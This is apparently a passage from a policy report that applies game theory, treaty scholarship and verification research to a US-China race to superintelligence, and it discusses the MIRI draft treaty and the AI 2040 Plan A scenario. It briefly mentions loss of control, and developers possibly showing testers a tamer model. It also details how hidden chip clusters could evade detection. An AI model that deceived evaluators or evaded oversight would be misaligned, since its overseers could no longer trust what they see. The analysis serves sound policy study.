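The critical probability is about 11 per cent with the paper's payoffs of 10 for C, 2 for T, 1 for P and 0 for S. Gan's formula also produces a trust dilemma when the chance of catastrophe from one state racing alone is 36 per cent, but the critical probability is then about 85 per cent. The two cases therefore require very different amounts of verification.

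A government needs little trust in its rival only if winning alone is much worse for it than mutual restraint. This condition matters more than the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that the critical probability falls as that gap widens, and that verification could therefore be "far from perfect". But if T (the payoff from winning alone) were 9 instead of 2 in the paper's table, the critical probability would rise to 50 per cent, even though mutual restraint would still be worth 9 more than mutual racing.

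The paper's example of a government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control supports the same conclusion. If that government cares only about survival, and building superintelligence first would keep China from building it, the government should hold back only when it is more than 90 per cent confident that China will hold back too. If it thought the chance of losing control was 50 per cent, it would need to be only 50 per cent confident. Imperfect verification is therefore enough for governments that already fear the technology.

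Winning the race may not be nearly as bad as losing it. Some of the dangers fall mainly on states that race each other, so they lower P (the payoff when both race) more than T (the payoff from racing while the rival holds back). A state whose rival is holding back has less reason to hurry and could spend some of its lead on safety. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that knows it is far enough ahead chooses complete safety. The risk of attack depends on whether the rival finds out in time and dares to strike a nuclear power. The concentration of power might appeal to the leaders who would hold it, and a one-party state already lacks a separation of powers.

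*The Manhattan Trap* has a good answer on loss of control, that a sudden jump in capability would be hard to manage even without a competitor. But much of its case assumes that states want security, not dominance. If so, a state that is safe under mutual restraint has nothing to gain by winning. Gan's formula assumes nearly the opposite, valuing full strategic control at four times survival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also oppose racing, lower T only until it equals C. A trust dilemma seems plausible between two governments that both fear loss of control and mainly want to be left alone. It is much less clear that Washington and Beijing both fit that description, or that each would believe the other does.

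*The Manhattan Trap* argues that gradual progress probably wouldn't give anyone a decisive advantage, because other states could keep pace or interfere. A decisive advantage would therefore require a leap, which is a further difficulty for reciprocity because the other side would have little time to punish the state that made it.

### When one breach can end the contest

To see how much this matters, suppose that a state that cheats for one period has a probability w of gaining a decisive lead, one so large that its rival can no longer punish it. It then gets W in every later period. If the attempt fails, its rival races for good and it gets P. Restraint pays at least as well as cheating if

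C ≥ (1 − δ)T + δ[wW + (1 − w)P].

As δ approaches 1, the one-off payoff T stops mattering. A perfectly patient state therefore cheats whenever

w > (C − P)/(W − P).

The table gives the highest chance of a decisive lead at which restraint still pays, using Gan's values for T, C and P. (These limits are again this report's own arithmetic.)

| Value of a decisive lead per period (W) | Limit on w at δ = 0.9 | Limit on w for a perfectly patient state |
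|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 65% | 68% |
| 5 | 36% | 38% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 20 | 7% | 8% |

A W of 3.2 means the winner keeps receiving what it got by racing alone. At 5, it has full strategic control in Gan's formula, with no further costs or risks. The higher values describe a government that prizes dominance more than Gan assumes. In the ordinary repeated game, a patient enough state always restrains itself, but here more patience soon stops helping because the benefits of a permanent lead last as long as those of mutual restraint.

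The state that holds back also has more to fear. Suppose that W is 10, δ is 0.9 and a state gets nothing once its rival has a decisive lead. How confident must the state that holds back be that its rival is playing grim trigger and not simply racing?

| Chance that one period of cheating is decisive (w) | Confidence needed for restraint |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3% |
| 5% | 9% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 15% | 73% |

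A state that is 50 per cent confident in its rival should restrain itself if the chance is 10 per cent but race if it is 15 per cent. Fairly small changes in what governments believe about the technology could therefore end their cooperation, even if neither has cheated.

These figures may still overstate the case for restraint, because they treat a mutual race as a stalemate worth 1.0 per period. Suppose instead that a race could produce a winner, and each side has an even chance of getting 10 or nothing. Suppose also that there is a 40 per cent chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. Leaving aside the cost of racing, the gamble is worth 3.0 on average, more than the 2.5 from mutual restraint. The threat of a race would then not deter a government that simply compared averages, though a government that cared mainly about survival would still refuse the gamble.

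The danger of winning, however, discourages cheating. Even if cheating were certain to produce a decisive lead, a perfectly patient state would refuse to cheat if the chance of losing everything in the process were high enough. That chance would have to reach 50 per cent if W were 5 and 75 per cent if W were 10. Some people do think superintelligence is this dangerous, but a government that put the chance at 10 or 20 per cent would cheat to get the lead.

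### Why the state ahead can't promise its way out

The likely winner may be unable to avoid trouble by promising to share what it wins, because the promise may not be believable. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains why, using a model in which two states divide a stream of benefits and either can fight for a larger share, although fighting destroys part of the total. One state is growing stronger. To keep the other from attacking while it still has the advantage, the rising state has to offer at least as much as the other could get by fighting now. It can give up everything it has in this period, but anything more has to come later, when the other state can foresee that it will be strong enough to refuse.

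War follows when power shifts more in one period than the two sides together would lose by fighting. In a simple version where states are very patient and war destroys a fraction d of what is at stake, the declining state attacks if its rival's chance of victory is about to rise by more than d/(1 − d). This threshold is about 11 percentage points if war destroys a tenth, and 25 if it destroys a fifth.

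This can happen even if neither side misunderstands the other. Powell gives the example of Britain in 1939, which became more willing to fight as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. If a race for AI has the same structure, openness alone won't prevent a conflict, because the weaker side may correctly foresee what is coming and act before it happens.

If a nuclear war would destroy more than half of what is at stake, the formula requires a shift of more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. But a state could instead sabotage its rival's data centres or attack them through their software, which would destroy much less. And if AI undermined nuclear deterrence, as *The Manhattan Trap* warns it could, the stronger side would also lose less by attacking.

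Powell finds the same mechanism when striking first brings an advantage. A state that negotiates gives its rival the chance to attack first. This is perhaps the closest parallel to a limit on AI, because a state that holds back this year also gives its rival the chance to break out first. In the military case, no division of the benefits is safe if the advantage of striking first is too large compared with the cost of war. A breakout wouldn't necessarily destroy anything, so its costs might deter a state even less.

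### When states care about who gets more

So far we have assumed that each state cares only about its own payoff. Realist scholars of international relations argue that states also worry about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with their rivals, because a rival can turn its gains into power. This concern clearly applies to an AI race. Washington might reject a limit on training that helped China more than the United States, even if both were better off.

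A simple way to include this is to subtract some share of the rival's payoff from a state's own. If each state subtracts half, the lowest discount factor at which grim trigger works in the running example rises from 0.32 to 0.69. At a discount factor of 0.9, grim trigger can sustain restraint until the share reaches about 83 per cent. If a state subtracts its rival's whole payoff, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both worth zero to it, so it has no reason to cooperate, however patient it is.

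Critics of the realist argument accept that relative gains hinder cooperation between two states, but argue that they matter much less if the states didn't face a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. This holds for a strong trust dilemma like the one in *The Manhattan Trap*, where a state would have to subtract more than 80 per cent of its rival's payoff from its own before it preferred to race alone. But Gan's formula with a 36 per cent risk gives a much weaker trust dilemma, and subtracting just 5 per cent turns it back into a prisoner's dilemma.

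Relative gains also matter less when there are many competitors, because two states that cooperate can both gain on everyone else. This applies less to the United States and China, which have most of the leading programmes and mainly measure themselves against each other. Reciprocity between them can therefore work only if their leaders fear a shared catastrophe more than falling behind.

### How likely is a decisive lead?

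No one knows the value of w, and it depends on more than the length of a country's lead. Scher and colleagues estimated a six-month American lead, but whether that could be decisive depends on how much AI improves in those six months.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe AI development as a series of capability levels. They argue that a state one level ahead probably couldn't dominate its rival, but a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15. A six-month lead would be worth one level if AI advanced two levels a year, and fifteen levels if it advanced thirty. The speed of progress near the highest levels therefore matters more than today's gap.

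A climb that fast might come from AI systems taking over AI research. Each generation would help build a next one that is even better at research, a process called an intelligence explosion. Researchers disagree about whether progress would keep accelerating or soon slow down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work suggesting that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which makes catching up with the frontier easier than advancing it. But they allow that more efficient algorithms might avoid those diminishing returns, because each system could find better methods for training its successor.

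They also list ways a state that was behind could catch up. It could steal from the leader's AI companies, which they rate at about level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, while keeping out a determined great power takes level 5. It could also train its own model on the answers of a better one, or sabotage the leader's data centres. And an intelligence explosion might leave no state in control of the result, so that none could dominate the others. These possibilities make a decisive lead less likely, but the chance of one is not negligible. For a government that sets W at 10, a 17 per cent chance is enough to justify cheating.

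The evidence also goes out of date quickly. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues cited a survey that gave AI a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at every job by 2060, and they warned against hype. By July 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote that many researchers and decision-makers expected AGI (AI that at least matches the most competent people at all kinds of mental work) within ten years. They still thought that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little, researchers moved freely between countries and anyone could download many leading models. Two governments that agreed to a limit based on one year's estimate of w might have to reconsider the limit the next year.

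The estimates can also affect the race. If Washington says that the first country to build AGI will dominate the rest, Beijing has more reason to start racing, whether or not the claim is true. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that the argument for racing could be self-fulfilling in this way.

### Smaller steps and shared technology

States can't choose how AI progresses, but they may be able to reduce how much either could gain before the other responds. One approach is to divide a large act of trust into many small ones. Two governments might hold back for a month, check on each other, and then hold back for another month, rather than agree to a ten-year pause and trust each other to keep it.

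Suppose a year of cheating would bring a 30 per cent chance of a decisive lead, with a W of 10. That is well above the limit of 17 per cent, so even a perfectly patient state would cheat. But if the chance is spread evenly over the year and the rival can discover a breach and respond within a month, cheating brings only about a 3 per cent chance of a decisive lead, and restraint is clearly the better choice.

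Powell describes a model of Fearon's that supports this idea in a different setting. Two states bargain over territory, and each concession makes the state that receives it stronger and able to demand more. War never breaks out as long as each concession shifts the balance of power only slightly. It can break out when a single piece of land, such as a mountain pass, suddenly shifts that balance. In Powell's version of the model, where war destroys a fraction of what is at stake, the shift has to be fairly large to cause war.

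AI development may also include large, sudden steps. If systems suddenly became able to automate most AI research, nearly all of the year's 30 per cent chance might fall in a single month, and monthly checks would no longer be enough. A step that both sides expected to be decisive would also undermine restraint in the periods before it, just as a known end date does. Small steps help only if each one takes longer than the other side needs to notice a breach and respond.

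The leader could also share technology, so that the state behind can still race if the leader breaks the deal. The United States might give China access to some of its models or methods in return for Chinese restraint. A smaller gap makes it less likely that one period of cheating would put the leader out of reach. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest that sharing discoveries could reduce enmity, which makes the race safer in every version of their model.

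But sharing leaves both states worse off if the deal fails and they race. In their model, when capabilities are public and enmity is 1, a leader ahead by 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.5. If sharing reduces the gap to 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90 per cent chance of disaster. This greater danger also makes the threat of racing more effective, because both sides have more to lose. If P in the running example fell from 1.0 to 0.5, a perfectly patient state with a W of 10 would keep to the deal until w reached 21 per cent instead of 17.

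Emery-Xu and colleagues propose sharing for nearly the opposite purpose. They want agreements that identify states too far behind to win and offer them technology or other transfers in return for staying out of the race. Their example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries forgo nuclear weapons and get help with peaceful nuclear technology. This can work for a country with no realistic chance of catching up. China is too close to the lead for such a deal, so the United States would have to share technology to keep China in the race, and any US administration that proposed this would have to explain to voters why it was helping the country's main rival.

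## What does a treaty add when no court can enforce it?

If the United States and China signed a treaty on AI and one of them broke it, the other could not count on a court to enforce it. The International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, can hear a dispute between states only if both accept its jurisdiction. A state that wins there can ask the UN Security Council to enforce the judgment, but the United States and China can each veto enforcement. A treaty between them therefore has to be self-enforcing, like an unwritten understanding.

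Rivals can still have a reason to write a treaty. Signing it doesn't in itself change the payoffs, but the treaty can change how often each side catches the other cheating, how often honest conduct looks like cheating, how fast a response comes and how long the deal is likely to last. These all affect whether restraint is in each side's interest.

### What the clauses can change

In *After Hegemony* (1984), Keohane argued that states create international institutions mainly to get information and to make bargaining easier. They often keep an institution they have come to dislike, because building a new one would be harder. On this view, a treaty makes reciprocity more accurate rather than replacing it.

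A shared definition of a breach reduces false alarms. In the running example, with a δ of 0.9 and false alarms in 5 per cent of honest periods, two periods of racing after each alarm were enough to deter cheating. Each state averaged about 2.4. If the two governments disagreed about what counted as a breach, honest conduct might set off an alarm 20 per cent of the time. Two periods of racing would then no longer deter cheating, because honest conduct would do much less to prevent an alarm. Deterrence would take three periods, and each state's average would fall to about 2.0.

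A treaty can provide for inspections, which raise the chance of catching a cheat and shorten the delay before a response. Intelligence agencies would watch the other side's data centres without a treaty, but they couldn't go inside and check what the chips are being used for.

A body that hears disputes can help the two sides agree on who was at fault. Contrite tit for tat fails when a state that broke the limits doesn't believe it did anything wrong, and a joint finding might persuade it. But hearings take time, and a government that waits for a ruling gives a real cheat longer to get ahead.

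A treaty can require notice before withdrawal, which distinguishes leaving from cheating. A government that announces its exit lets its rival prepare to race from the day the limits end, so it can expect the payoff from both sides racing (P) rather than from racing alone (T). Notice helps when a government has openly changed its mind, because the other side gets time to prepare or to offer better terms, but it does nothing to stop a secret breakout.

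Breaking a treaty may also damage a state's reputation more than breaking an informal promise. If the extra damage were a one-time loss of 0.7, T would fall from 3.2 to 2.5, the same as C, and cheating would bring no gain even in the period when it happened. But if cheating might also bring a decisive lead worth 10 per period, the same damage would make little difference. At a δ of 0.9, it raises the highest chance of such a lead at which restraint is still the better choice from about 16 per cent to 17 per cent. Reputation can therefore discourage small violations, but it does very little to deter the breakout that each side fears most.

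Finally, a treaty binds the state and not only the government that signed it, which can raise δ. Suppose that every four years a new US administration has a 50 per cent chance of dropping an informal understanding but only a 20 per cent chance of leaving a treaty. If a government also discounts next year by 5 per cent, δ is about 0.80 for the understanding and 0.90 for the treaty. The yearly chance of detection needed to deter cheating is then 12 per cent under the understanding and 5 per cent under the treaty. The 50 and 20 per cent figures are invented, and the real gap may be smaller. President George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without asking the Senate, even though the treaty had needed the Senate's consent thirty years earlier.

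### When states prefer something less formal

In *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991), the political scientist Charles Lipson gave four reasons governments avoid treaties. They may want to avoid a visible pledge, skip ratification, keep the freedom to change the terms, or settle quickly. A treaty makes a promise more credible because the state publicly stakes its reputation on it, so a government that expects to change its mind will prefer a less public agreement.

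In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal rate an agreement by how binding it is, how precise it is, and how far it lets a third party interpret and apply the rules. A compute cap could be binding and precise but still leave each government to judge whether the other is complying.

Abbott and Snidal expect states to choose harder law when cooperation is valuable but cheating could do great damage and would be hard to detect. They expect softer law when nobody can foresee how the rules will work out, or when the rules touch closely on sovereignty. Limits on frontier AI fit both descriptions. Cheating could be disastrous and hard to detect, but nobody knows what a given compute cap will mean in five years, and neither government wants foreign inspectors near its most secret computers. A treaty could combine hard and soft law by making the duties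 to declare chips and admit inspectors binding and hard to change, while putting the cap in an annex that officials could revise.

Treaties are slow to negotiate, which is a serious problem for a compute cap. The START treaty of 1991 took nine years of on-and-off negotiation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP chosen at the start of a nine-year negotiation would, by the time it was signed, allow models that had needed about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP when the talks began, almost 20,000 times as much.

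Ratification is harder in the United States than in China. Two-thirds of the US senators present must consent to a treaty, so 34 can block one, and neither party has held the 67 seats needed to pass one alone since the 1960s. In China, the decision belongs to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which is unlikely to defy the party leadership. Chinese negotiators might reasonably wonder whether an American signature would lead to ratification. But a president who gets 67 votes has shown that many senators of the other party accept the limits, which makes the next president less likely to abandon them.

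A president could instead ask both houses of Congress for ordinary legislation, which is how Congress approved the first US–Soviet limits on offensive missiles in 1972. An agreement made on the president's authority alone would be quicker still, but the next president could end it just as quickly. It might also be unlawful, because a 1961 act requires a treaty or new legislation before the US government takes on an obligation to limit American armaments in a militarily significant way. It is unclear whether a cap on training runs by private companies would count as such a limit.

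### Do states keep treaties because the treaties ask so little?

In *On Compliance* (1993), the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue that states generally mean to keep the treaties they sign, because they negotiated the terms to suit themselves and because reconsidering every obligation each time it came up would waste effort. They blame most violations on unclear wording, on governments that lack the means to comply, and on the time it takes to change what a country does. They think sanctions are costly and seldom work well, so treaty bodies should manage these problems through reporting, discussion and practical help.

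Some breaches of an AI agreement would surely be of this kind. The two governments might disagree about whether the compute a company spends on improving a model after its first training counts toward the limit. A cloud provider might rent chips to several customers without realising that they were working together on a banned training run. Two years of racing would be a foolish response to either.

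George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that good compliance records prove little, because states mostly sign treaties that require them to do what they would have done anyway. They measure the depth of an agreement by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. If a compute cap were set above any training run that either country was planning, both would comply perfectly, but the cap would have no effect. Deeper agreements are worth more, but they also make cheating more tempting, so they need stronger enforcement. In the running example, if a tighter limit doubled the gain from a period of cheating from 0.7 to 1.4 and left C and P unchanged, the inspectors would have to be twice as likely to catch it.

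Past treaties can't easily settle this, because nobody can see what the states would have done without them. For AI, the answer probably depends on the limit. Management may be enough for incident warnings or shared testing, where each side gains little by cheating and can survive the other's mistakes. It is not enough for a cap that holds both countries well below what they could build. Chayes and Chayes ask whether a treaty achieves an acceptable overall level of compliance, and such a cap would have to prevent every breakout if a single one could be decisive.

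In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett asks how to write enforcement into a treaty's own terms. He argues that the treaty has to make states want to join as well as comply. It can do this by restricting trade with non-members, paying countries that would otherwise lose, or taking effect only when enough countries have joined. States must also be better off carrying out a punishment than withholding it, or nobody will believe the threat. Gan applies the same test to a pause on AI.

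Barrett considers getting countries to join a treaty harder than stopping members from cheating. The worst a member can do is behave like a non-member, so a treaty strong enough to stop countries from staying out should also stop them from cheating. This reasoning works for pollution but is much less convincing for an AI race. Secret cheating can give a country a bigger advantage than openly refusing to join, because its rival is holding back instead of racing too. An AI agreement could therefore attract every country that mattered and still fail because one joined in order to cheat.

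### A draft treaty that would stop the race

Proposals with treaty language began to appear in 2023. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Scher and colleagues published a much fuller draft in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Their draft has fifteen articles, each with a commentary.

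The treaty defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, an ability no inspector could test for. But it counts any unauthorised development above the agreed limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a state that finds an illegal training run doesn't have to prove what the run was for.

The limits cover old models as well as new ones. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and people could already download many of them. The draft therefore lets people keep using such models but caps further training of them at 10²³ FLOP. For new runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data and use only methods on an approved list. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

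The chip rules support the compute limits. Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could keep outside a monitored facility, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Companies would still own their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are, but foreign inspectors would have continuous access. If the inspectors couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

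Members could normally buy AI chips from each other but would normally refuse to sell them to non-members. Barrett recommends this kind of incentive to join. Sales of chip-making equipment would need the agreement of both Washington and Beijing, because a country might join, build factories and then leave. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits nuclear inspectors under a separate arrangement. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

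An Executive Council, at first consisting only of the United States and China, would run the agreement and supervise a technical body. The deadlines are short by the standards of arms control:

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Move all large chip clusters into declared facilities | 120 days from entry into force |
| Update the register of clusters | Every 90 days |
| Give notice before moving AI chips | 14 days |
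| Acknowledge another member's complaint | 36 hours |
| Explain the conduct complained of | 5 days |
| Admit inspectors to a suspected secret site | 24 hours after the Council approves |
| Give notice of withdrawal | 12 months |

The head of the technical body could tighten a compute threshold at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. The Council could also amend the treaty without further ratification. These powers would let outdated rules be updated, but the Senate would have to consent to a treaty that a future president and the Chinese leadership could rewrite between them.

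The Council decides by consensus, which is a serious weakness. China and the United States could each veto an inspection of a suspected site on its own territory, or block a finding that it had broken the treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection of a suspected site goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. The American and Chinese governments would still receive everything the technical body learned, and a veto would look suspicious. But each would have to reach its own verdict on the other, much as it would without a treaty.

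Each member would also have to act on its own verdict. A member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may take what the draft calls "protective actions". It should normally start with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. If these fail or there is no time for them, it may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and other members promise not to retaliate.

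Scher and colleagues spell out the threat because they think a clear threat deters better and written conditions make it harder to abuse. The promise not to retaliate is probably the least self-enforcing clause in the draft. A nuclear power whose data centres had just been bombed would respond according to its interests at that moment, and the attacker, knowing this, might not dare to strike.

The exit clause is also demanding. During the twelve months' notice, a departing state would have to give up its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable, and it would remain subject to protective actions afterwards. A government that wanted to leave in order to race would be unlikely to agree to disarm first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and point out that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite UN sanctions.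 They mention stronger options that they left out of the draft, including switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips.

They don't expect the two governments to sign all this at once. On one path they sketch, the leaders start with a joint declaration and a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Later, the governments exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and warn each other of major training runs. They negotiate treaty limits only after these early steps, which would depend on reciprocity.

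Scher and colleagues also respond to several objections. They agree that a system for tracking chips and researchers risks helping authoritarian governments, but think this risk is smaller than that of a few people controlling superintelligence. Another objection is that the draft leaves too many chips in existence. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but under the draft it would only have to seize its own data centres. Scher and colleagues kept the chips so that people could go on using today's AI, and they rely on monitoring and the will to enforce the rules. They also concede that the agreement gives up the American lead, which might be the hardest part to get through the Senate.

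Some people who also fear superintelligence object instead to the length of the halt, possibly decades. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the AI Futures Project considered a complete and permanent pause, which it calls Plan S, but preferred a slowdown during which safety research continues. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who did some of the writing for the project's plan, gives three reasons for not waiting too long. Arms control agreements tend to break down after a few years or decades. A small hidden project might eventually succeed. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a dangerous model might one day need only a university's computers, which inspectors could not track. The MIRI draft would ban research into better general-purpose training methods and more efficient chips to prevent the last of these, but it is very doubtful that two governments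 could enforce such a ban for decades.

### Plan A: a slower race under joint control

Plan A, published in July 2026, is a story rather than a legal text. It describes, year by year, what would happen if the American government made only good decisions while everyone else acted in their own interests. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan, calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the deal.

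The 2029 agreement assumes that each side will cheat if it can. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips and move nearly all existing ones into the audited data centres. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare.

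Unlike the MIRI draft, which would stop frontier AI from advancing, Plan A lets it advance under a ceiling on capability that both governments raise at the same time and rate. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek go on training and selling models under that ceiling. Other countries follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth, but get no real vote. This exchange is close to Barrett's idea of paying countries to take part.

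During the pause in Plan A, the two countries keep their expert-level AI systems in guarded data centres and use them to work out how to make stronger AI safe. In 2040, if they are confident that the systems are doing what people intend, they restart development and give the systems the final say over a few dangerous decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons, partly to stop either government from breaking the deal or starting a war. Plan A would then have the enforcer that treaties between great powers have always lacked, but only after the two governments had kept the deal without one for eleven years.

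In the scenario, China has a clear reason to sign: it shares the fear of a catastrophe, and an enforced tie would suit it because it is behind. But the same tie is a loss for the United States if Washington cares about relative gains. Plan A therefore assumes an American president who has decided that the race is more dangerous than giving up the lead.

*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* criticizes that assumption, arguing that a scenario meant to test a policy can't take for granted the political change the policy needs. A reader who commented on AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that a government convinced of the danger would leave superintelligence to private companies, and thought it would more likely take over the companies. Semafor reports a more basic objection from people who want faster progress and reject the idea that superintelligence would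 inevitably destroy humanity.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how governments would make compute use visible but includes no procedures for making decisions. This matters most for the capability ceiling, because Washington and Beijing would have to agree repeatedly on how capable the next models may be, and whichever side expected to gain from a higher limit would press for one. The MIRI draft at least specifies that nothing changes if the two disagree.

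A ceiling on capability is also a poor way to define a breach. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to cap capability, but they capped compute because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A company might therefore break Plan A's capability ceiling by accident, and its government might find out only when the model was finished.

*Executive summary: AI 2040 (Plan A)* lists seven ways the plan could fail, including the collapse of the first treaty and verification technology proving harder to develop than expected. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the plan's authors individually give it a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and that they estimate about a 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously damaged within ten years. If that risk were the same every year, a deal made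 in 2029 would have about a two in three chance of reaching the pause in 2035 intact, and a roughly even chance of reaching 2040.

These odds need not tempt either side to cheat early. A yearly risk of about 6 per cent and a 5 per cent discount for impatience give a δ of 0.89, which is more than enough to sustain reciprocity in the ordinary repeated game. It matters more how advanced the two countries' AI would be if the deal failed. If the MIRI draft broke down, they would resume racing from models not much better than those of 2025, provided the research ban had worked. If Plan A broke down in 2036, both would already have AI systems as good as the best human researchers, and the race to superintelligence might be short.

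## How could each side tell whether the other is cheating?

Reciprocity, like the MIRI draft and Plan A, relies on each government knowing what the other's data centres are doing. The information a government needs depends on the limit.

| Limit | What the other side needs to know |
|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Whether something went wrong and nobody reported it |
| Shared testing or safety standards | Which model the developer tested, and what the tests found |
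| A cap on chips or data centres | How many there are, and where |
| A cap on training runs | What every large group of chips is computing |
| A ban on some kinds of research | What researchers are working on |

Most proposals focus on chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, explain that electricity has too many other uses for inspectors to account for all of it, while algorithms and data take up too little space to find. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which are much harder to hide.

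To tell whether a developer is cheating, inspectors need to answer four questions: whether it did the computing it declared, whether that computing followed the rules, whether its known data centres did anything else, and whether it has hidden data centres. A cheat will choose the method that inspectors are least likely to catch. If they would catch 99 per cent of false records but only 10 per cent of hidden data centres, a cheat would hide a data centre, and the real chance of catching it would be 10 per cent.

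*Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts the methods into those that need little or no access to the suspected country, those that need its approval, and those that need rules about the chips. A state relying on reciprocity alone would have only the methods that need no approval.

### What a government can learn without permission

Satellite images are probably the best place to start. AI chips give off a lot of heat, so a large data centre needs cooling equipment that is visible from above. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate how large a data centre must be for this equipment to reveal it. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts and fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but they need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only about 3 per cent of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling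 tower. A thousand H100s need only the kind of chiller found on hospitals and supermarkets, and a hundred fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

The evidence for a 10 MW threshold is thin. It comes mainly from an image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed the few smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this. Intelligence agencies may well do better than the classifier.

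Whether 10 MW is good enough depends on the cap. The following times assume that H100s run at their full speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Real training runs would take perhaps two or three times as long.

| H100s | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 4 months | Over 300 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | 3 years |
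| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 hours | 4 months |

A state could break the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in four months with a container of chips that no satellite would spot. Koopmanschap and Barten list two other proposals that ban only training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. Breaking that cap within a year would take more than 30,000 H100s, which would be hard to miss unless someone had made a great effort to hide them.

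But even a perfect picture of a data centre doesn't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions, because the same chips can do both.

Electricity records might reveal a data centre whose cooling equipment is hidden, because data centres draw a large and unusually steady load. But so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, some of which use up to 500 MW. The power company owns the records, so a foreign government would need the company's cooperation or a spy there.

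Sales records show who bought the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch looked only for large sites and found the buildings that house just 15 per cent of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the others and leave roughly a million unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster could then have no more than about a million chips, but that limit is very high, since a million H100s could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 12 days.

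A government can also test any model that a foreign company puts on sale. This is a good way to check a limit on what companies release, but it misses models they keep for their own use. A dishonest developer might recognise the testers and give them a tamer version. Baker and colleagues also point out that the tests don't show how the developer trained the model.

Spies can in principle answer all four questions about a training cap. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for its Gemini models, so a foreign agency would have many people to recruit or hack. But a state could restrict a secret project to a small, closely watched group, and it will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the programming. Acting on spies' reports is also awkward, because a government that publishes its evidence may lose the source.

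All these methods work less well against a state that is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a secret site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, although they think the upper end would be difficult. A state might build underground or inside an ordinary factory. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers data centres on the sea floor. Heat, noise or images might still reveal one, and it is unclear whether anyone could build one there large enough for frontier training. Baker and colleagues note that few companies have experience of building underwater, so a state that hired one would create new potential informants.

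### What inspectors, sensors and interviews could add

Under an inspection agreement, each side would first declare who owns its large clusters, where they are and what they do. Any undeclared cluster would then be a breach, whatever it was for.

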